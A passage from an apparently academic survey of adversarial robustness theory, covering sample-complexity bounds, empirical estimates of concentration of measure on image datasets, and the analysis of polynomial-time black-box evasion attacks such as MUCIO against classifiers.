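
### Why other definitions give cheaper learning

Under the corrupted-instance definition, the number of examples looks completely different. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, study learners that must give every permitted alteration of an input the original input's label. They measure the complexity of a class by its VC dimension $d$, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the class has no corrupted-instance risk, then

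$$O\!\left(\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

examples are enough. Without that assumption, the learner aims to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best classifier in the class, and $\varepsilon^2$ replaces $\varepsilon$ in the denominator. Both rates match the lower bounds for ordinary learning, so in the worst case over classes of a given VC dimension, robustness costs at most a constant factor in data. Earlier bounds had been exponentially larger.

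This doesn't contradict the lower bounds for the error-region definition, because that definition also depends on the true labels of altered inputs, and the learner may never have received any input like them.

The two definitions also differ in how good the best available classifier is. Under the corrupted-instance definition, even the best classifier may have a high risk. Suppose that the inputs are uniform bits, the two true labels are equally common and the attacker may change $3\sqrt{n}$ bits. Any classifier outputs one of the two labels at least half the time, and the attacker can change almost any input into one that receives that label. The attacker can therefore cause an error on nearly every input whose true label is the other one, and these make up half of all inputs. No classifier can have a corrupted-instance risk much below 1/2, and a classifier that always gives the same answer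 achieves 1/2. A learner can match this best possible result with very little data, but the resulting classifier is useless.

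## Whether image data meet the assumption behind the bounds

The bounds for attackers with unlimited computation depend on concentration of measure. Concentration is hard to prove for photographs because nobody can write down the distribution that produces them. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) say it is unclear whether the bounds apply to images, and they propose estimating concentration from a dataset instead.

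### Estimating concentration from samples

Write $S_r$ for a set $S$ of inputs after expansion by $r$. The quantity to estimate is

$$H(\mu,r) = \inf\Big\{\Pr_{x \leftarrow D}[x \in S_r] \;:\; \Pr_{x \leftarrow D}[x \in S] \ge \mu\Big\},$$

which is the smallest probability that a set of probability at least $\mu$ can have after expansion. (The papers write $\alpha$ for this threshold.) No classifier with a base error of at least $\mu$ can have an error-region risk below $H(\mu,r)$. Every set $S$ is also the error region of some classifier, namely one that agrees with the truth outside $S$ and disagrees with it inside. If $H(\mu,r)$ is close to 1, robustness is impossible for imperfect classifiers. If it is close to $\mu$, concentration puts almost no limit on robustness.

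The fraction of a sample that falls in a set is a good estimate of the set's probability if the choice of set does not depend on the sample. A search that may pick any set violates this condition badly. For example, suppose a sample consists of 10,000 uniformly random strings of 10,000 bits, and $S$ consists of any 100 of them. $S$ then contains 1% of the sample. Any two of the strings differ in nearly half of their positions, so changing up to 304 bits cannot turn any of the other 9,900 strings into a member of $S$, and the estimated risk is 1%. By the bound for uniform bits, the true risk for any set with probability 1% is at least 99%.

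The remedy is to search only a family of simple sets. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues prove that if the sample frequency of every set in the family, and of every expanded set, is within some small $\delta$ of its true probability, then the estimate differs from the true minimum over the family by at most $\delta$, after a shift of at most $\delta$ in the threshold $\mu$. The condition on expanded sets rules out many families, because simple sets can have complicated expansions. No suitable guarantee is known for sets defined by a neural network, and when the researchers tried such sets, the results on training images did not hold for new ones.

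If the attacker may change every pixel value by at most $r$ (the $\ell_\infty$ distance), each candidate error region is everything outside $T$ boxes. For straight-line distance, each candidate is a union of $T$ balls. The estimate converges to $H(\mu,r)$ as $T$ and the number of samples grow together, but we cannot infer from this how accurate it is for a particular dataset. Because a search over a limited family may miss a set that expands less, the estimate can only be too high, apart from sampling error.

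### The 2019 estimates for digits and photographs

The main experiments used MNIST, which contains small grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. They set $\mu$ to 1% for MNIST and 5% for CIFAR-10, roughly the error of the best classifiers at the time. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

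For per-pixel budgets, the search finds dense clusters of images and keeps the error region away from them, because a region that touched a cluster would soon cover it when expanded. It ranks the training images by their distance to their fiftieth-nearest neighbour, groups the densest into $T$ clusters and draws a box around each cluster. Everything outside the boxes becomes the error region, whose expansion is then measured on separate test images.

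On MNIST, the estimated minimum risk rose from 3.6% at a budget of 0.1 to 9.9% at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, it was 8.1% at 2/255, 18.1% at 8/255 and 28.8% at 16/255. At 16/255, the estimate was only 19.8% on the training images, so the search overfitted even with a restricted family.

On CIFAR-10, the expanded regions had much lower probabilities under straight-line distance. A region with a probability of 5.14% expanded to only 5.83% at a budget of 0.49, and a region of 5.12% expanded to 6.56% at a budget of 0.98. On MNIST, a region of about 1% expanded to 2.2% at a budget of 1.58 and to 10.1% at 4.74. The region found by an earlier method from Gilmer and colleagues expanded more, to 23.4% at the larger budget.

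The authors also repeated the search with $\mu$ matched to the error of three published robust classifiers, two from Madry and colleagues (2018) and one from Schott and colleagues (2019).

| Data and budget | Classifier's ordinary error | Classifier's error under attack | Probability of the region found | Probability after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel (Madry) | 1.20% | 10.70% | 1.35% | 8.28% |
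| MNIST, 1.5 straight-line (Schott) | 1.00% | 20.00% | 1.08% | 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel (Madry) | 12.70% | 52.96% | 14.22% | 29.21% |

The error under attack was measured with the corrupted-instance test, so the comparison assumes that the changes preserve the true label. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's risk is 24 percentage points higher than the 29% risk of a region with a larger base error, so concentration cannot explain the difference. But this does not show that anyone could have trained a classifier with a risk of 29%. To build a classifier that is wrong exactly on that region, one would have to know the true label of every input and deliberately mislabel the inputs in the region. The authors say that learning such a classifier might be infeasible.

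The gap was small on MNIST with a per-pixel budget. The authors concluded from this that Madry and colleagues' classifier was close to the limit, but a better search soon undermined that conclusion.

### Half-spaces

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with half-spaces. Expanding a half-space gives another half-space, so the expanded sets are no more complicated than the originals. The distance to one also has a simple formula. If the half-space is $\{x : w \cdot x + b \le 0\}$, the per-pixel budget needed to reach it from an input outside is

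$$\frac{w \cdot x + b}{\sum_i |w_i|}.$$

The search takes the directions in which the data vary most, tries several modified versions of each, and places the boundary so that a fraction $\mu$ of the sample lies on the wrong side.

They first tested it on artificial Gaussian data with 784 independent coordinates, for which the true minimum risk is known. With $\mu = 5\%$ and a budget of one standard deviation per coordinate, that risk is 25.95%. The half-space search gave 26.4%, while the box method gave 89.8%. On images, the new estimates were lower in every setting, as these results on test data show.

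| Dataset | $\mu$ | Per-pixel budget | Boxes (2019) | Half-spaces (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 3.64% | 1.35% |
| | | 0.3 | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| | | 0.4 | 9.92% | 1.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2/255 | 8.13% | 5.28% |
| | | 8/255 | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| | | 16/255 | 28.83% | 7.34% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 5% | 0.3 | 17.46% | 8.01% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 5% | 0.01 | 10.17% | 5.56% |

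The risk can never be below $\mu$, so the minimum for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 lies between 5% and about 6.3%, allowing for sampling error. Even a perfect search could lower the estimate by little more than one percentage point. For MNIST at 0.3, the estimate is 1.75%, far below the 10.7% risk of the classifier that had seemed close to optimal.

Gaussian data can also produce low values under a per-pixel budget, so low values alone do not show that images are unlike Gaussians. In the artificial test, the attacker could change each of the 784 coordinates by one standard deviation, a straight-line distance of 28, which is about the typical length of an input. The best error region still expanded only from 5% to 26%, because it depended on a single coordinate and changing the other 783 had no effect.

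The straight-line results are a sharper test. For Gaussian data, Prescott and colleagues give the minimum risk as

$$H(\mu,r) = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation in the direction of greatest variation. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. If these were independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.25, a straight-line budget of 0.49 would raise the risk from 5% to at least 62%. The 2019 search found a region that expanded to only 5.8%.

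Correlation between pixels can account for a difference of this size. Suppose that a classifier is wrong on the brightest 5% of photographs. An attacker with a straight-line budget of 0.49 can change the average of a photograph's 3,072 values by at most 0.009. If the pixels were independent, average brightness would have a standard deviation of 0.0045, so the attacker could move a photograph by two standard deviations. In real collections, some photographs are bright all over and others are dark all over, so average brightness varies more. If its standard deviation is, say, 0.125, the same attack moves a photograph by 0.07 standard deviations and raises the risk from 5% to about 5.8%.

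*It Is All About Data (2023)*, a survey, mentions a suggestion that MNIST may be highly concentrated. The estimates do not support this at the usual per-pixel budgets. But none of them uses Hamming distance, so they do not show how concentrated images are when the attacker may change a few pixels by any amount.

### Concentration in another sense

Some later papers seem to claim the opposite because they discuss a different kind of concentration, in which most of the probability lies in a set of very small volume. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) argues that natural images are "concentrated" in this sense and that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) renames this property "localization" to avoid confusion.

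According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the assumptions behind the proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable don't hold for localized data. This is true of proofs that assume each class is spread smoothly over the input space, but not of every concentration result. For example, halving every coordinate of a uniform distribution on the solid cube shrinks its volume by a factor of $2^n$ but leaves all Hamming distances the same. The new distribution is localized and still concentrated under Hamming distance.

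Localization does not guarantee robustness either, because the classes may lie too close together. A stronger version that also requires the classes to be well separated does guarantee it, but according to the 2026 paper, this version is generally intractable to check for real images. Low concentration similarly removes one obstacle to a robust classifier without showing that the classes are separated or that a learner could find the boundary between them.

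### Restricting the search to disputed images

The region that expands least may be one that no sensible classifier would get wrong. Zhang and Evans (2021) illustrate this in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* with two Gaussian clusters, one for each class. The region that expands least lies at the far end of one cluster, where every simple learning method gives the right label. Real mistakes tend to occur near the boundary between the clusters. The brightest 5% of photographs would be an equally implausible error region.

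Zhang and Evans therefore admit only regions whose labels people dispute. Let $\eta_y(x)$ be the share of people who give image $x$ the label $y$. They define the label uncertainty of $x$ as

$$1 - \eta_{c(x)}(x) + \max_{y \neq c(x)} \eta_y(x),$$

and the uncertainty of a region as the average over its images. If 70% of people choose the official label and 20% choose the runner-up, the value is 0.5. It is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label and 2 if everyone agrees on a different one.

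They used CIFAR-10H, which contains labels from many people for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. More than 80% of the images have an uncertainty below 0.1, and the average over all images is also below 0.1. For the robust classifiers from RobustBench, the misclassified images had an average uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23. They then repeated the search, requiring an average uncertainty of at least 0.17.

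For classifiers with at least 8% ordinary error, at a per-pixel budget of 8/255, the estimated limit on robust accuracy fell from about 90% to about 82%. The best classifier of the time had a robust accuracy of 66%, 24 points below the older limit. Disputed labels might account for eight of those points, leaving 16 unexplained.

The true limit may be higher than the 82% that Zhang and Evans describe as the most one can hope for under these conditions. Their search places boxes one at a time, so it may miss a region that meets the same requirements and expands less. Using half-spaces had already lowered one estimate from 18.1% to 6.3%. The 82% limit also applies only to classifiers whose mistakes fall on sufficiently disputed images.

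They also had a robust classifier abstain on the 2% of test images with an uncertainty above 0.7. This raised its robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%, close to the 60.7% it would have reached if it had failed on all the omitted images. This supports the link between disputed labels and attacks, but a deployed classifier would not have a panel of people to label each input first.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

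The classifiers in these comparisons are old. In an April 2026 copy of RobustBench, the top entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Madry and colleagues' 2018 classifier had a corresponding robust accuracy of 47%.

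Some papers report higher figures, but on weaker evidence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 robust classifiers at this budget and reports a highest score of 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. RobustBench lists the same classifier at 73.10% because a stronger attack succeeded on more images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% under AutoAttack for its own classifier, which has an ordinary accuracy of 95.76%.

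The top RobustBench entry is therefore wrong on 6.3% of unaltered images and 26.3% under attack. The second figure is below 29.2%, the lowest risk the 2019 search found at Madry and colleagues' base error, but the results are consistent because the newer classifier makes half as many errors on unaltered images. The attack still adds 20 points to its error, whereas expanding the best half-space added only about one point, so a gap that concentration does not explain remains after eight years of progress.

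The comparison with the 82% limit is less direct because that estimate assumed an ordinary error of at least 8%. The best current classifiers have lower errors: 6.3% for the RobustBench leader and 4.2% for Wu and colleagues' model. A fair comparison would need a new search with a lower threshold and a check that these classifiers' remaining mistakes still fall on disputed images.

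## Polynomial-time attacks with black-box access

Where concentration of measure holds, almost every input has a misclassified input nearby, but an attacker still has to find it. For inputs with independent coordinates, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed in 2018 that a polynomial-time attacker can find one by querying the hypothesis, the ground truth and a sampler of inputs. Their bound on the number of changes was much larger than the bound for attackers with unlimited computation. In 2019, Etesami and colleagues brought the two bounds within a constant factor of each other.

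### The 2018 theorem

Suppose that $D$ is a product distribution over inputs with $n$ coordinates and that distance is Hamming distance. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's Theorem 3.3 says that the $\mu$-to-$\rho$ computational robustness is at most

$$b = \frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{n\,\ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}.$$

A single efficient attacker can raise the risk to $\rho$ with an average budget of $b$ against every classifier whose base error is at least $\mu$. Its running time is polynomial in $n$, $1/\mu$, $1/(1-\rho)$ and the number of bits needed to write one coordinate. The target $\rho$ must be below 1 because the formula is infinite at 1. The coordinates may be bits, real numbers rounded to finite precision or anything else, and each may have its own distribution. The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier's internal structure.

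If $\mu$ and $\rho$ are constants, the budget is of order $\sqrt{n}$. If the attacker wants to bring the risk to within one over a polynomial in $n$ of 1, the budget is still a vanishing fraction of the input as long as $\mu$ shrinks more slowly than $\log n/\sqrt{n}$. (A remark elsewhere in the paper reverses the symbols in its conditions on $\mu$. The condition here is the one in the theorem.)

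### How the attack chooses coordinates

The attacker goes through the coordinates in order and decides whether to keep or replace each value. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the final input lies in the error region if the first $i$ coordinates stay as the attacker has left them and $D$ generates the rest afresh. Then $p_0$ is the base error, taken here to be exactly $\mu$. Once all $n$ coordinates are fixed, $p_n$ is 1 if the altered input is misclassified and 0 if it isn't. The attacker tries to raise this probability from $\mu$ to 1.

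The attacker cannot calculate $p_i$ directly, so it estimates it by sampling. It fixes the first $i$ coordinates, fills in the rest with random values many times, queries $h$ and $c$ on each completed input, and counts how often they disagree. It then applies two rules with a threshold $\tau$. Under the gain rule, if some value of the next coordinate would raise the probability by at least $\tau$, the attacker uses the best value it can find, whatever the original value was. If the gain rule doesn't apply, the attacker uses the loss rule, which replaces the original value if keeping it would lower the probability by at least $\tau$. Otherwise, the attacker keeps the original value.

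Suppose $\tau = 1/4$ and the three-bit majority classifier is wrong on every string with at least two ones. The probability of error starts at 1/2. Setting the first bit to 1 raises it to 3/4, so the gain rule applies. Setting the second bit to 1 then raises it to 1, and the attacker leaves the third bit alone. Each of the first two bits was already 1 half the time, so the attack changes one bit on average. An attacker that always moves to the nearest mistake changes only 5/8 of a bit on average. The efficient attacker changes more because it decides on each bit without using the later ones. For example, it changes 011 to 111, although 011 was already misclassified.

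The loss rule matters when a coordinate has many possible values. Suppose each coordinate is 0 with probability $1/n$ and the classifier is wrong on every input that contains no zeros. Its base error is about 37%. No single choice raises the probability of error by more than about $1/n$, so for large $n$ the gain rule never applies. But a zero anywhere in the input would reduce that probability to 0, so the attacker replaces each zero it reaches. A random input contains one zero on average, so the attacker raises the risk to 1 with an average budget of one change.

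An attacker that had to choose its coordinates before seeing their values could do very little here. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody adapted their method from work by Kalai, Komargodski and Raz on coin tossing, in which several parties send messages that jointly determine a random bit and an attacker tries to bias it. The attack in that work takes exponential time, and the attacker must decide which parties to corrupt before seeing their messages. For messages longer than one bit, it also cannot always choose the direction of the bias. An evasion attacker can see the whole input, so it can use the loss rule.

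The method relies on the coordinates being independent. Because they are, the original coordinates that remain after the attacker has replaced some of the early ones still have the distribution it used in its estimates. If neighbouring pixels of a photograph are correlated, the attacker would be estimating what happens when later pixels match the altered ones, while the real later pixels match the original ones. Etesami and colleagues extend the method to dependent coordinates only for a process that generates each new coordinate after the attacker has altered the earlier ones, as in coin tossing.

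### Where the factor $1/\mu$ comes from

The threshold $\tau$ has to be small because losses can accumulate without triggering a rule. Suppose $\tau$ is between 1/4 and 1/2 in the three-bit example. If the first bit is 0, the probability falls by only 1/4, so the attacker does nothing. If the second bit is also 0, the probability falls by another 1/4 to zero, and the attack fails. The attack therefore succeeds on only three quarters of inputs.

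To bound this kind of failure, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody consider the changes in probability at the coordinates the attacker keeps. Each change is smaller than $\tau$ in size, because otherwise one of the rules would have applied. The average change is non-negative, because the gains and losses at each coordinate would cancel exactly without an attack, and the loss rule removes only losses.

Azuma's inequality says that a sum of $n$ such steps is $-s$ or lower with probability at most $e^{-s^2/(2n\tau^2)}$. Replaced coordinates never lower the probability, so the attack can fail only if the kept coordinates together lose at least $\mu$. With perfect estimates, this gives

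$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le e^{-\mu^2/(2n\tau^2)}.$$

To keep this below $1-\rho$, the attacker needs a threshold of

$$\tau = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{2n\ln(1/(1-\rho))}}.$$

The number of replacements follows from $\tau$. Each one raises the probability of success by at least $\tau$ compared with leaving the coordinate to chance, and the total increase cannot exceed $1-\mu$. The average number of replacements is therefore at most

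$$\frac{1-\mu}{\tau} = \frac{1-\mu}{\mu}\sqrt{2n\ln\frac{1}{1-\rho}}.$$

The factor $1/\mu$ appears because the drift accumulated over $n$ small steps, which is of order $\tau\sqrt{n}$, must stay below the starting probability. A smaller base error requires a smaller threshold, which makes the guaranteed bound on the number of replacements larger. The constants in the theorem are somewhat larger than these to leave room for sampling errors.

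### Comparison with drawing a new input

For inputs of one million uniformly random bits, a base error of 1% and a target risk of 99%, the theorem guarantees an attack that changes up to about 460,000 bits on average. This is only slightly better than the crude attack described earlier, which replaces the input with an unrelated misclassified string and changes about 500,000 bits.

The bound is less useful for shorter inputs. With a 1% base error and a 99% target, it falls below $n/2$ only when the input has more than about 850,000 bits. At 10,000 bits, it is about 46,000, which exceeds the length of the input. The comparison also depends on the distribution. If each bit of a million-bit input is 1 with probability 10%, two random inputs differ in only about 180,000 places, so replacing the whole input changes far fewer bits than the bound allows. The bound is more useful for less accurate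 classifiers. With a 10% base error, it is about 46,000 changes for a million-bit input.

These figures are guarantees for the worst possible error region, and the attack can do much better on a particular one. Suppose the error region is a Hamming ball of probability 1%, the shape that best resists an unlimited attacker. For the million-bit input, the proof's threshold is about 2.3 in a million, and each bit the attacker fixes at first raises the probability of success by about 27 in a million. By a normal approximation, the gain rule keeps applying for roughly 5,500 bits, by which point that probability exceeds 99.9%. About half of those bits already had the right value, so the attacker changes about 2,800 bits, far fewer than 460,000.

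A polynomial-time attack can also require a very large number of queries. At the accuracy used in the proof, a single estimate for the million-bit input requires more than $10^{21}$ random completions. The proof uses that accuracy for convenience, so a practical version could use far fewer completions, but it would still have to detect probability changes of a few parts in a million at each of a million coordinates.

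### Thresholds that scale with the probability

Etesami and colleagues removed the factor $1/\mu$ by changing how the attacker measures gains and losses. Their algorithm, MUCIO, also reads the coordinates in order and estimates the same probabilities, but it replaces a coordinate if some value would multiply the current probability by at least $e^{\lambda}$, or if the original value would multiply it by at most $e^{-\lambda}$. For small $\lambda$, these thresholds correspond to a relative change of about $\lambda$ in either direction.

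With perfect estimates, this attack always succeeds. If keeping a coordinate's original value would bring the probability to zero, the attacker replaces it, however small the probability already is. The probability therefore never reaches 0, and because it must be either 0 or 1 after the last coordinate, it ends at 1. In the three-bit example, the attacker can now use a lenient threshold. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\ln 2$, it changes a bit only when keeping it would make success impossible. It turns 001 into 011 and 100 into 101, and it leaves every misclassified string unchanged. Its average budget is 5/8 of a bit, the smallest possible.

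To count the replacements, Etesami and colleagues follow the logarithm of the probability, which has to rise from $\ln\mu$ to 0. Each replacement contributes at least $\lambda$. At the kept coordinates, the probability itself does not fall on average, but its logarithm can fall slightly. For example, if a probability is equally likely to rise or fall by 1%, its average stays the same, while the average of its logarithm drops by about 0.00005. In general, this loss is at most $\lambda^2/2$ per coordinate. If $K$ is the number of replacements, it follows that

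$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[K] - \frac{n\lambda^2}{2} \le \ln\frac{1}{\mu}.$$

The best choice is $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln(1/\mu)/n}$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[K] \le \sqrt{2n\ln(1/\mu)}.$$

For unlimited attackers, McDiarmid's inequality gives an average budget of $\sqrt{n\ln(1/\mu)/2}$, exactly half of this. So for product distributions, restricting the attacker to polynomial time at most doubles the budget that this general argument guarantees.

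A real attacker has to estimate probabilities, and very small ones are hard to estimate with low relative error. MUCIO therefore stops if the probability falls below a preset fraction of $\mu$. Etesami and colleagues use a version of Azuma's inequality for the logarithm to show that this rarely happens. If the attacker accepts a failure probability of $\delta$, the average budget rises by at most $\delta$, so a risk of 99% takes almost the same budget as one of 99.99%. The running time is polynomial in $n$, $1/\mu$ and $1/\delta$.

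The table compares the bounds for inputs with a million coordinates and a target risk of 99%.

| Base error | Average changes, 2018 bound | Average changes, 2019 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46,000 | 2,146 |
| 1% | 460,000 | 3,035 |
| 0.1% | 4.6 million | 3,717 |
| 0.01% | 46 million | 4,292 |

The 2018 bound is uninformative in the last two rows because it exceeds the number of coordinates. The 2019 bound is below half a percent of the input in every row, and at a base error of 1% it is about 150 times smaller than the 2018 bound. The new threshold starts at about 30 in a million, compared with 2.3 in a million for the fixed threshold, and is about 1,500 in a million once the probability reaches one half. The attacker can therefore ignore many small changes that it would have responded to under the fixed threshold.

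The 2019 bound also holds for much shorter inputs. With 10,000 bits and a base error of 1%, it is about 303 changes. On uniform bits the actual number can be lower, since the bound counts every time the attacker sets a bit, even if the bit already had the chosen value.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's bound becomes useless for accurate classifiers, those whose error $\mu$ is below about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Etesami and colleagues point out that ordinary learning algorithms can get below this threshold, since their error can shrink like one over a polynomial in the number of training examples. MUCIO remains efficient at such error rates, but not when $\mu$ is exponentially small, in which case only the bounds for unlimited attackers apply.

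### Attackers that may change only a few coordinates

An attacker with a worst-case budget has to stop after $k$ changes to any one input. The analysis of MUCIO bounds the probability of needing $k$ or more replacements by approximately

$$\frac{e^{n\lambda^2 - k\lambda}}{\mu}.$$

The best choice here is $\lambda = k/(2n)$. To keep the probability below $\delta$, the attacker then needs a cap of about $2\sqrt{n\ln(1/(\mu\delta))}$. The paper's final cap multiplies two logarithms, but its proof supports this smaller value, which also agrees with its main theorem. For a million coordinates and $\mu = \delta = 0.01$, the cap is about 6,100 changes, or 0.6% of the input.

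The estimate soon becomes useless as the cap shrinks. At a base error of 1%, it is below 1 only if $k$ is at least about 4,300, so it doesn't show how much an attacker gains from changing, say, 100 coordinates out of a million.

*Polynomial-time targeted attacks on coin tossing for any number of corruptions* (Etesami, Gao and colleagues, 2021) studies coin tossing in which an attacker sees each of $n$ messages just before its sender broadcasts it and may replace up to $k$ of them to try to make the final bit 1. If the messages are the independent coordinates of an input and the final bit is 1 exactly when the classifier is wrong, this is an evasion attack with a worst-case budget of $k$. The attacker's bias, which is the increase in the probability of a 1, is then the increase in risk.

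A simple guarantee for small $k$ follows from the 2018 rules. Suppose the attacker follows them with perfect estimates but stops after $k$ replacements. By Azuma's inequality, a threshold of $\tau = \mu/\sqrt{2n\ln 4}$ ensures that the attack without a cap fails on at most a quarter of inputs. If the capped attack uses all $k$ replacements on at least half of the inputs, it raises the risk by at least $k\tau/2$. If it doesn't, it finishes with replacements to spare on more than half of the inputs. It can fail on at most a quarter of all inputs in this way, so the risk is at least 1/4. In either case,

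$$\text{risk} \ge \min\left(\frac{1}{4},\; \mu + \frac{\mu k}{3.4\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

For a million coordinates, a base error of 1% and a cap of 100 changes, this guarantees a risk of only 1.03%. On uniform bits, an otherwise unlimited attacker with the same cap can reach at least 1.7%. Neither increase is large in absolute terms. An accurate classifier on a product distribution may therefore lose little accuracy to an attacker that can change far fewer than $\sqrt{n}$ coordinates, if its errors are favourably located.

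### Gaussian inputs and straight-line distance

Hamming distance is often a poor measure for real-valued inputs, and Etesami and colleagues also obtain results for some other distances. For Gaussian inputs, they start with the $\ell_1$ distance, which is the sum of the sizes of the changes to all coordinates. They represent each of the $n$ coordinates by a block of $n$ random bits, because the number of ones in such a block is approximately Gaussian. The attacker runs MUCIO on the resulting string of $n^2$ bits and translates the result back into real-valued coordinates.

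Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the attack flips on the order of $\sqrt{n^2} = n$ bits. Each flip moves a coordinate by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the total change is of order $\sqrt{n}$. With the logarithm included, the bound is $O(\sqrt{n\ln(1/(\mu\delta))})$, the same form as for Hamming distance.

The result for Euclidean distance is weaker. Nearly every Gaussian input has coordinates no larger than about $\sqrt{\log n}$, so changing $k$ of them moves the input by at most about $\sqrt{k\log n}$. MUCIO changes about $\sqrt{n}$ coordinates, so it moves the input by roughly $n^{1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. A computationally unlimited attacker needs a distance of only $O(\sqrt{\ln(1/(\mu\delta))})$, which does not grow with $n$ if $\mu$ and $\delta$ are constants.

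On the unit sphere, the efficient attack moves an input by about $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for an unlimited attacker. These distances still become small relative to the length of the input, which is typically $\sqrt{n}$ for a Gaussian. But the ratio between the efficient and unlimited budgets grows with $n$, unlike for Hamming distance. Efficient attackers may not need larger changes on these distributions, because a method designed for straight-line distance might do better than one that counts changed coordinates.

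### Why the attacker has to query distant inputs

An attack's query complexity, the subject of *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020), is the number of queries it needs. The most obvious way to look for a misclassified input within some distance of $x$ is to query inputs within that distance. Etesami and colleagues prove that this can require exponentially many queries, even when the error region contains half of all inputs.

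Write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$. Suppose the error region consists of all strings $z$ with

$$a_1z_1 + a_2z_2 + \dots + a_nz_n \le 0,$$

where each $a_i$ is a random sign that the attacker doesn't know. With a million bits, this sum has a standard deviation of 1,000. Consider an input for which it equals 1,000. A flip lowers the sum by 2 if $a_i$ and $x_i$ have the same sign and raises it by 2 if they don't. The attacker can therefore reach the error region with 500 flips, but only if every one of them lowers the sum. If it chooses the bits at random, the probability of this is about $2^{-500}$.

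More random flips don't help much, because those that raise the sum offset most of those that lower it. With 5,000 flips, the attacker succeeds about once in a trillion attempts, and with 50,000, about 2% of the time. Etesami and colleagues extend this argument to every non-adaptive attack, one that chooses all its queries before seeing any answers. For any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ and large $n$, every such attack that makes polynomially many queries within distance $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the input fails to find a mistake reliably for some error region that contains half of the space.

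Choosing each query based on earlier answers gives the attacker no advantage if every query stays within the permitted distance. The attack ends as soon as an answer reveals a misclassified input, so every earlier answer must have shown a correctly classified one. The attacker could therefore work out the whole list of queries in advance by assuming that each input would be correctly classified, which makes the attack non-adaptive.

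Distant inputs are more informative because the answers vary. In the example, a random string is misclassified half the time. If the attacker fixes one bit at the value that lowers the sum, the misclassification rate rises to about 50.04%. Detecting such a small difference takes several million random strings, but the difference reveals the sign $a_i$, and the attacker can repeat the test for each bit. The 2018 attack and MUCIO both work this way. The strings they query first differ from the original input in about half of their bits, although the final string differs from it in very few.

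The lower bound applies to attackers that know nothing about the error region except its size. An attacker that knew the classifier was a half-space, or had a similar classifier to study, might be able to choose the right 500 flips with few queries or none. A defender could not block MUCIO by looking for queries close to one another, since many of its queries look like ordinary independent inputs.

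### The cost of querying the ground truth

Both attacks query $c$ as often as they query $h$. That is feasible if a program can compute the correct label, but the attacks make too many queries for a person to supply the labels.

Suppose an attacker runs MUCIO on a million bits against a classifier with a base error of 1%, and accepts estimates within 0.1% of their true value. The proof requires much greater accuracy, but this is enough for the threshold, a relative change of 0.3%. Each estimate near the start still takes about 100 million random strings. The whole attack could take up to $10^{14}$ queries, and a person labelling one string per second would need about three million years. Finding a misclassified string by random sampling takes only 100 labels on average, so a human attacker could easily find a mistake, but not one close to a given input.

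The attacker does not need to query $c$ if it only wants to change the classifier's prediction. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody note that their method also covers such attacks. The attacker replaces the error region with the set of inputs to which $h$ gives some chosen label, which it can recognise by querying $h$ alone. If $h$ gives that label to half of all inputs, the 2019 bound is $\sqrt{2n\ln 2}$, or about 1,180 coordinates out of a million. But on uniform bits, changing about this many coordinates can also change the true label of most inputs, so without querying $c$ the attacker cannot tell whether the new prediction is a mistake.

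An attacker often knows which parts of an input determine its true label. For example, a spammer can leave the advertisement in a message unchanged and alter only the filler text around it. Every version is still spam, so a query to the filter shows whether the filter misclassifies it. Suppose there are 10,000 filler positions with independent contents, and the filter misses 1% of the versions that contain this advertisement. The 2019 bound then applies to the filler alone, and the spammer can get a typical version through with about 300 changes and no queries to $c$. This condition on the filter is stricter than the original theorem's, because the errors must occur on messages with this advertisement. A filter may misclassify 1% of all mail yet catch every version of this advertisement, in which case the attack would find no version that gets through.

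An attacker could also train a second classifier and use it in place of $c$. The attack would then find inputs on which the two classifiers disagree. With two labels, exactly one classifier is wrong on each such input, but it may be the attacker's. Even if the second classifier is much more accurate on random inputs, the attack may find its few mistakes instead if they are easier to reach. The attacker can check by asking a person to label the final input, which takes one query instead of $10^{14}$. If the second classifier is wrong, the attacker has to try again, and the theorem no longer guarantees eventual success.

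## When limits on the attacker's computation protect a classifier

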